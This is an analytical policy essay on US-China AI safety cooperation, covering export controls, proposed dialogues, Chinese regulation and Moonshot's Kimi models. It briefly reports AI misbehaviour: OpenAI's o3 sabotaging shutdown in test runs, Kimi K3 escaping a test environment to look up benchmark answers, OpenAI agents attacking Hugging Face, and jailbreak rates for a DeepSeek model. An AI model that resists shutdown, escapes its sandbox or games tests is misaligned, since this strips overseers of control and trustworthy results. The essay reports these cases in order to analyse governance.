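Amodei thought American companies should slow down by no more than the length of their lead over Chinese projects. A Chinese lead, he wrote, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He argued that Chinese developers would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

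Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Shultz also denies that American companies are carefully preventing these risks, since AI researchers have spoken out about the danger and OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of "concerning" behaviour by its models. Both points are fair. Because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, it would also profit from some of the restrictions Amodei wants, but that does not make him wrong about the danger.

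His own figures suggest he needs China's cooperation more than he admits. He thinks "an extra year or two" for work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead in models is only months. Under his rule, American companies could not take a full year unless China slowed down too or export controls widened the gap. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He wants the United States to pause, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if that fails and Beijing is determined to race.

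Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies to the follower's-advantage argument by measuring the US lead in computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Companies use it both to develop new models and to run existing ones, and Parrack would slow only the development. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China to run AI workers and defences (8.5 units against 0.5, where one unit is China's total).

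Parrack's argument is a strong answer to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could still have far more AI at work. But this depends on export controls remaining effective, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or the secrets behind them. He would use part of a slowdown to improve security. His argument also makes a US-China agreement less urgent, since he thinks the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead.

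Amodei's fear of military domination is harder to assess. Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories. Military power also depends on more than AI, since building drones takes minerals, engineers and a production line. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even a country with a huge advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never be sure of destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons first. If Fearon is right, falling somewhat behind would be less disastrous than Amodei suggests, and a deal that narrowed the American lead would carry less risk.

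If Amodei is right, however, China has just as much reason to fear a large American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A critic who thinks the lead will decide who dominates the world has to expect China to think so too. That belief makes China less likely to accept second place, but also makes an unlimited race more dangerous for the United States.

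### A technology without warheads to count

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. An inspector can count missiles in their silos, but the same AI model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see the same computers each time. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they then edited the text.

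Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more careful version of this argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose military and commercial secrets, because civilian and military AI often work the same way and are deeply mixed together. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need distinctive facilities, which inspectors can examine without seeing much of the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe still propose governing AI through a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

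An agreement could instead count inputs rather than models, as MIRI's draft does with computing power. Dodge and Hochberg say that inputs are not suitable for inspections or ceilings either. Yet they also want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, and even to control chips "already in the wild". That policy would require tracking chips. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, also assumed this was possible when he told the Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025).

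Dodge and Hochberg admit that export controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case about servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They treat these leaks as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but they want to fix them with stricter enforcement of export controls. They need to explain why enforcement would work for export controls but not for a treaty.

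Those who think rivalry rules out an agreement could point out that export officials can count chips as they leave factories in friendly countries, while treaty inspectors would have to find them inside China, along with any that China had made for itself. AI does offer something to count, then, but someone still has to show that inspectors could count it.

The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology is strongest against bans on particular uses. If China promised not to use AI to plan attacks on power grids, inspectors would have no special machine to look for. A limit on the largest training runs would be much more ambitious but may be easier to verify, because such runs need a great many chips.

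### Which agreements the critics reject

Dodge and Hochberg oppose AI arms control altogether. The others object mainly to agreements that would cost the United States its lead.

| Critic | Would reject | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | Arms control on AI, and international governance frameworks in general | No agreement with China; they want the United States to deny it technology |
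| Trump | Global regulation, or anything that slows American companies | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Bessent | Terms that endanger the American lead | Shared best practices and warnings about incidents |
| Amodei | A pause, or relaxed export controls | Coordination on safety, if the United States can check compliance |

According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS News that China and the United States could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, but he welcomed the incident channel that the two governments had announced in September.

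Dodge and Hochberg call international frameworks a diversion at best and in reality "an attack vector". They give good reasons to reject a treaty that relies on trusting China or gives it technology, but they don't explain what Washington would lose by telling Beijing that an American model had escaped. They also take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously, citing a 2025 Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown. Amodei concludes from similar evidence that American companies should slow down. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", but they don't say how it would keep control of models built that quickly.

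## The view that only limited cooperation is feasible

Several American specialists agree with Dodge and Hochberg that Beijing will not accept binding limits on AI for now, but still want the two governments to work together on safety. Nearly all would start by having officials compare how they test AI models. They disagree about what this should lead to, and about whether Washington can discuss safety with Beijing while denying it chips and the best American models.

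### Five proposals

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that each government should make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he writes that coordination is unlikely to take the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too." He thinks talks can still spread good safety methods and show each side what the other is doing, so that leaders don't assume their rival has given up on safety to win a race.

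Sheehan argues that Americans could learn whether China is working on a risk without having to trust its officials' assurances. A Chinese official can easily say that his government takes a risk very seriously, whether or not it does. But technical knowledge is hard to fake, so an American engineer who questioned him about the risk for two days would probably find out whether anyone in Beijing had worked on it. Sheehan admits that a government that understands a risk may still not act on it.

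MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and set strict rules for it. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly and exchange methods for dealing with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as faulty code that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither side would make concessions in return for information. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim at a treaty "or even shared norms", though they allow that red lines might come up once the two governments trust each other more.

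In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) want the two countries to agree on a few severe dangers that threaten both, and then to discuss how to look for them without revealing what they find. For example, scientists can give volunteers in a secure laboratory a harmless task that resembles making a dangerous substance, and check whether those with an AI model do better than those with only published papers. American and Chinese officials could discuss how to run such an experiment safely while keeping secret the exact methods that got the model to help.

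The two kinds of information may be difficult to separate. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technology for making AI safer often has other uses. Sheehan would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. But nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement.

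Knight and Singer offer gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised gene edits that can be inherited, and brought its rules closer to Western ones, at least on paper. It did not need a treaty with the United States to do this, so the case is a good example of parallel action. However, China gave up little by banning such edits, much less than it would by holding back a valuable AI model.

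MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who wants more than an exchange of methods. He proposes a "crisis management mechanism" through which the two governments would define red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and use by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve.

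Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wants a narrow dialogue now and a much more ambitious agreement later. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that Trump should not seek an agreement yet, only the conditions for one. He would first close loopholes in export controls to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then be worried enough about American AI to negotiate, even if the United States offered only "modest constraints" on its own AI. MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, present McGuire as wanting the dialogue itself to produce limits on both countries' AI.

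McGuire expects China to keep such an agreement because Americans could use their superior models to catch it cheating. But he also says that any agreement reached today would be impossible to verify, and he doesn't explain how better models would reveal what was happening inside a Chinese data centre.

| Author | Rung they would start on | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular dialogue | Informal understandings like the one in Lima, and possibly red lines |
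| Sheehan | Regular dialogue | Binding agreements, as a bonus |
| Knight and Singer | A shared understanding of the worst risks, and a regular dialogue | Common safety baselines |
| Triolo | A crisis channel, with red lines that come close to banning some uses | Shared defences against cyberattack |
| McGuire | Regular dialogue about safety alone | Limits on both countries' AI, once the American lead is larger |

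The two governments had already agreed in September to set up an incident channel, which is where Triolo would start, but their agreement did not include his red lines. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would stop at about that point. Its *AI Dialogue with China* accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns negotiators to avoid binding commitments "at all costs".

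### Hackers with a powerful model

Xiao and Bessent both want cooperation to begin with preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, for example in cyberattacks. Bessent has warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control, by contrast, has mostly dealt with states that threaten each other.

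Suppose a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), removes its safeguards and uses thousands of copies to look for weaknesses in banks in Chicago and Shanghai. The five proposals imply quite different responses, though none deals with exactly this case.

MacCarthy and Schonander would try to make it harder for a gang to use an open model in a cyberattack before the model is released, because neither government could take it back afterward. American and Chinese officials would compare ways to measure how well a model can break into computer systems. They would also compare ways to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards, which is still an unsolved problem. Each government would then decide for itself what to require of its companies.

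Sheehan proposes that the two governments do much the same, and he identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as the Chinese office that could act on what it learned. The regulator already makes companies test their models before release. Companies spend the overwhelming majority of that effort on political and social content, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, but the regulator could use the same system to require tests for hacking ability. The American government has less power over its companies. Trump's order of June 2026 asks them to give agencies up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but they can refuse. A good test invented in the United States might therefore become compulsory in China first.

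Knight and Singer propose that the two governments discuss how to organise red teams, groups that attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, while keeping their best tactics secret. They also argue that Americans have reason to care about Chinese safeguards. US government researchers found that standard tricks got harmful answers from an earlier DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. If Chinese companies learned to close that gap, American banks would benefit as much as Chinese ones.

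Under Triolo's plan, the two governments would also have agreed in advance that attacks on banks crossed a red line, and would know whom to call when one began. In DigiChina's forum, he suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. The Shanghai bank might then get American help finding its weaknesses before the gang did.

McGuire would discuss the gang in a safety dialogue with China while cutting off its supply of American chips. If the cutoff worked, Chinese open models would fall further behind, and the gang would have to wait longer for an open model as good as the best American ones. That would give American banks more time, but it would not help the Shanghai bank. The controls also would not stop a gang that had stolen an American model.

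A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. The scholar suggests that the two countries rehearse their responses to AI emergencies, together or in parallel.

### Whether safety talks can be separate from chips and models

Four of the five proposals would keep safety talks separate from other disputes. Sheehan argues that a government must want to make AI safe, because it would do the work badly if it were only making a concession to someone else. He says Americans "should walk away" if Chinese officials only want to trade safety work for chips. Knight and Singer want talks that continue regardless of what else is happening between the two countries.

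MacCarthy and Schonander ask China not to raise chip controls or access to American models in the talks. They also ask the United States not to use the talks to hold back Chinese AI or push China to stop publishing open models. They note that the Trump administration itself encourages American companies to release open models.

McGuire also wants chips off the agenda, but his proposed separation is much less even-handed. He hopes export controls will change China's position on safety, so Chinese negotiators would have to ignore that pressure during the talks and respond to it afterwards. Anthropic likewise argues that a larger American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Triolo, quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, replied that presenting China's progress as the result of theft and loopholes "will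 make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

A few Americans would link export controls and AI safety on purpose. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Asia Society's *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition* would put chip controls and AI safety under one body.

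The Chinese case for linking AI safety to access to technology rests partly on the suspicion that "safety" is a pretext for holding China back. Pakistan's foreign minister expressed a similar view to the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A second argument is that the two subjects overlap, because a country needs chips to run AI defences and may need the best models to find weaknesses in its own networks.

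The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest example of the overlap. Anthropic announced in April that the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and eventually shared it with 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could strengthen their systems, but none of the organisations was Chinese. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access and that Chinese officials also asked without success.

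The American government then combined safety and export policy itself when it used an export control order on 12 June to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 for approved American users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such limits also shut out allies and foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence everyone needs in a crisis. The June order also makes it hard for American officials to tell Beijing that export controls are unrelated to AI safety.

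Still, Washington has a good reason to refuse to share Mythos with Chinese banks. Anyone who can use the model to find software flaws can also use it to exploit them, and giving a bank access could mean giving Chinese military hackers access too. The United States could share the fixes without sharing the model. China Books Review's *Before parity* notes that China benefits anyway when companies patch software used worldwide, though this would do little for systems used only in China.

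Open-weight models are also hard to separate from safety. The gang in the example could use one to attack, but defenders use them too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, told the Security Council that it turned to an open Chinese model instead. Beijing may also have doubts about openness, since CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes draft Chinese export controls that suggest a possible move away from open weights.

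In practice, China has been willing to talk without getting relief from chip export controls. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* quotes the US trade representative as saying that the two sides did not discuss the controls at the May summit, where China agreed to the AI dialogue. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the omission partly to China's progress towards making its own chips, which made relief less urgent. In September, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the Nvidia H200s that Washington had licensed. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that month, according to Roytburg, but Xi accepted the incident channel in a text that did not mention them.

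MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that the United States and China can hold technical talks without settling the dispute over chips. But China has given up almost nothing in these talks, so its behaviour gives little indication of what it would want in return for slowing its AI companies down. Triolo argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that American chip policy will prevent any international safety regime that includes China. He was wrong if he meant a dialogue and a channel for communication, but he may yet prove right about limits on AI development.

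### Amodei and Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi and Trump met at the White House, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global system of alerts. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again.

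Amodei would start with a more ambitious step than Sheehan, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but neither country should find it difficult to accept. Most governments have already renounced these weapons, so the ban would add most if it also obliged them to stop private groups from making them. A contributor to ChinaFile's discussion suggests doing this by screening orders for synthetic DNA or agreeing on safeguards for AI models. The United States and China have used a different order from Amodei's, starting with an incident channel, and they have no ban or verification.

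Both companies would profit from some kinds of regulation. Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the demanding safety standards the two favour, and according to a Fudan University analysis, Amodei's policy proposals also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would favour the two companies much less than compulsory testing would. Their larger problem is that only a day earlier, at the UN, Trump had rejected global control of AI.

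### Whether modest talks are too slow

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the dialogue will take at least one to two years to produce a set of narrow measures, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. If both are right, models will be at least 8 to 64 times as capable by then, by whatever measure McGuire is using.

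The Asia Society blames the delay partly on how both governments are organised. In the United States, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The security agencies have more authority but less experience of testing. The presidents can order their officials to talk, but the talks will not produce much until each side has an office that can both evaluate a model and act on the results.

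Sheehan's approach partly answers the objection because neither government has to wait for the other. The Chinese regulator could add a test for hacking ability as soon as it had a good one, without a summit or a signed agreement. A treaty would almost certainly take longer, and McGuire's plan requires the United States to extend its lead by most of a year before serious negotiations begin.

Slow talks can also make later agreements quicker. During the Cold War, American experts told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission. RAND found that earlier contacts helped make this exchange possible, while a lack of them hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. If an AI accident caused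 similar alarm, officials who already knew each other and had agreed on what to measure could act faster. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope for this purpose, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea.

These answers work better for misuse than for loss of control. Banks can use today's methods to find and repair many of their weaknesses, but Sheehan says that even the best scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. The two governments therefore have no such method to exchange, and an exchange would not remove the pressure on companies to skip safety work when a rival is about to overtake them.

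The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) therefore called for the September talks to consider the speed of AI development. *Before parity* proposes a smaller step in that direction. When a new American model passed a defined level of ability, defenders would get time to catch up, and Beijing would promise to allow the same time if its models ever overtook American ones. In the paper's example, banks in both countries could repair their systems before a gang got hold of a model that powerful.

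Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly, but he does not say how they would know it was insufficient. They could use the dialogue to agree in advance on a warning sign that would oblige them to discuss slowing down, such as a model that escapes its test environment in both countries' tests.

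## Whether Chinese conduct matches the statements

People who want a treaty with China, people who think rivalry rules one out, and people who would settle for technical talks disagree first about how far to believe Beijing. A short calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to show how much its statements should count. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that the Chinese government is sincere, meaning that it would keep limits on AI that outsiders could verify. Xi then says that AI must stay under human control. If 95% of sincere governments would say this, and 80% of insincere ones would too, the official's estimate should rise only to about 34%:

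0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

Now suppose Beijing makes its companies hold back a profitable model until it passes a safety test. If half of sincere governments would do that, but only 10% of insincere ones, the estimate should rise from 30% to about 68%:

0.30 × 0.50 ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.68

These percentages are invented. The estimate changes a lot only when a sincere government is much more likely than an insincere one to do the thing in question. Ten statements would raise the estimate to about 70% if each were independent evidence, but Chinese officials repeat lines that the leadership has approved, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. A list of quotations like MIRI's makes it easy to count repeated statements as independent evidence. With the same percentages, an official who looked for an act that required a real sacrifice from Beijing and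 found none should lower the estimate to about 19%, as long as Beijing had a fair chance to perform one.

The act also has to be about safety, because a government might restrict AI to protect its own power or companies whether or not it meant to keep a treaty.

### China's binding rules

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. The most important are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so companies cannot pass by refusing everything.

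Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The Interim Measures also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese developer could train a dangerous model and use it in-house without being subject to them.

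The table covers the main measures, including some that do not bind anyone.

| Measure | Binding? | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Political control, with some consumer protection |
| Labels on AI-generated content, 2025 | Yes | Preventing fraud and rumours |
| Ban on AI partners for minors, 2026 | Yes | Child protection |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, revised yearly since 2024 | No | Safety and political control |
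| Safety commitments by 17 companies | No | Safety and reputation |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Not as drafted; they would be if adopted | State security and commerce, with some safety |

Complying with the Interim Measures is expensive for companies, which shows that the Chinese state can make AI developers test their products before launch. It would need that power to enforce a treaty at home. But a government that cared only about its own political security would have written much the same rules, so they are little evidence of whether China would keep limits agreed with Washington. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the official idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Americans could reasonably share that view and still want Chinese models to withhold instructions for making nerve gas.

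More recent rules deal with harm to users rather than loss of control. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a ban that would make companies lose some customers. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability for harm caused by AI. The provider of a software service is liable only if it was at fault, but its duty of care is higher if the system is more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The standard for robots is stricter. The court seems to have wanted to encourage caution without deterring companies from building AI agents.

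### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese regulators' most extensive writing on extreme risks is in a nonbinding document. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a much fuller version in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer write that the committee covered nearly thirty risks in the 2025 version. It acknowledged that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed that developers keep sensitive material about these weapons out of their training data. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control.

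TC260 warns about AI outrunning human control in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published ten days before Xi went to the White House. MIRI added this warning to its memo. On the next page, however, the committee makes promoting AI innovation "the first priority" (第一要务), so a company that had to choose would know that the committee ranks innovation above caution.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than a speech to the UN. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have little reason to give its own officials technical instructions on loss of control. Ten days after publishing the 2025 version, TC260 followed up by inviting organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Rules for labelling AI-generated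 content also grew out of TC260's earlier work.

The framework could gain some force indirectly. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against it. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that since issuing its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration has relied on these yearly updates rather than rushing to issue new binding law. The framework is therefore better evidence than Xi's speeches that Beijing is worried about AI risks, but it is not evidence that Beijing would make sacrifices to reduce them. This fits the view that cooperation should start with technical exchange, since a Chinese committee that wants circuit breakers might welcome an American design for one.

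### Tests and safety ratings

Chinese institutes have begun testing for the dangers the framework lists. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy invites companies to register for its assessments. A company that expects to fail can presumably decline to register, and CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, could not compel it to take part.

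Officials may not feel much urgency. AI Safety in China reports that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because a loss of control was unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Outside ratings of Chinese developers are mostly poor. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded eight companies on safety practice. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D and Alibaba a D-minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C-plus. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, also got a D. The institute had conceded in an earlier edition that its grades partly reflected openness and self-regulation, which matter less in China because the state regulates more. That is a reasonable excuse for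 a missing policy document, but a weaker one for a model that follows attackers' instructions. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) reports that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, began its own monitoring in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a platform that tracks 15 developers worldwide for risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). The platform also covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so these trends don't describe Chinese companies alone. They do suggest that companies have done more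 about misuse, which hurts their customers now, than about loss of control, the risk Xi mentions to American presidents.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced one of its product's capabilities for safety reasons. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, had shown why this might be needed. UK AISI and CAISI, which test AI models for the British and American governments, examined K3 in July, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in one of ten tries. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. In August K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

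For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
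| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as avoiding the release of open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is narrower than making a harmless model. Moonshot met that aim at least in comparison with DeepSeek, because the cuts kept its model from being better than the open model that attackers could already get.

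Safety is the most natural explanation, but Moonshot gave up little. K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and coding is what most customers pay for. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to look responsible, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Beijing may also have influenced the decision. A week before the release, the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have filtered its training data well before that, though it could have known about the proposal in advance.

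Moonshot is a company, so its decision is weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would keep a treaty. It is better evidence for Matt Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel, because Moonshot acted for its own reasons and asked for no American promise. Other Chinese companies may be doing the same, since Concordia AI's briefings from the same autumn mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

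### Draft export controls

The Commerce Ministry's proposed export controls are the closest the state has come to a costly act. The draft, published on 16 October 2026, would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. If Beijing adopts it, some Chinese companies will lose foreign business. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted to keep AI "safe and controllable" and cited attacks on infrastructure that used AI-written malicious code.

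But the list also includes designs for stacked AI chips and methods for making solar cells, which have nothing to do with runaway AI. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the update was needed to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The ministry seems to use "losing control" here to mean losing control of who has the technology. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech had already found it unclear whether talk of such controls came from worry about AI's behaviour or about leaks of know-how.

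The draft also exempts AI technology that is already public through open source, so it would do little about the powerful models that Chinese companies give away, where the risk of misuse is greatest. Webster (2026) argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The exemption suggests it still prefers openness. A government planning to race would probably have written a similar draft.

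The Chinese state has therefore done nothing at home that matches the act that raises the estimate to 68% in the calculation. Lowering the estimate to 19% would be too harsh, because no one has offered China a mutual limit that it could accept by giving something up. But after nine years of statements, China's domestic conduct gives someone who began at 30% no good reason to be much above it.

### The promise of 2015

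In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, Sun (2026) says that abroad, China "always honors its commitments and follows through with action". His examples are a UN resolution, two plans for international cooperation and the founding of WAICO. China wanted all of these, so they are a poor test of whether it keeps promises that go against its interests.

The promise on cyber-espionage is a better example. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. Washington had threatened sanctions in the weeks before the agreement.

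The security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China and reported in June 2016 that their break-ins had fallen sharply. The fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so compliance alone does not explain it. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers. Another company, CrowdStrike, had reported new attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement.

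In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for years on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing called the charges fabricated. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from the ministry's hackers, who were harder to detect, taking over from the army's.

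Critics who think China would cheat on an AI treaty can fairly cite this case. It also suggests that American pressure changed Chinese behaviour for a while, and that the promise did not hold once relations worsened. Nobody inspected compliance, and each side could dispute who had stolen what and for whom. An unverified promise not to use AI in some kinds of cyberattack would have the same weaknesses.

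### Nuclear talks and autonomous weapons

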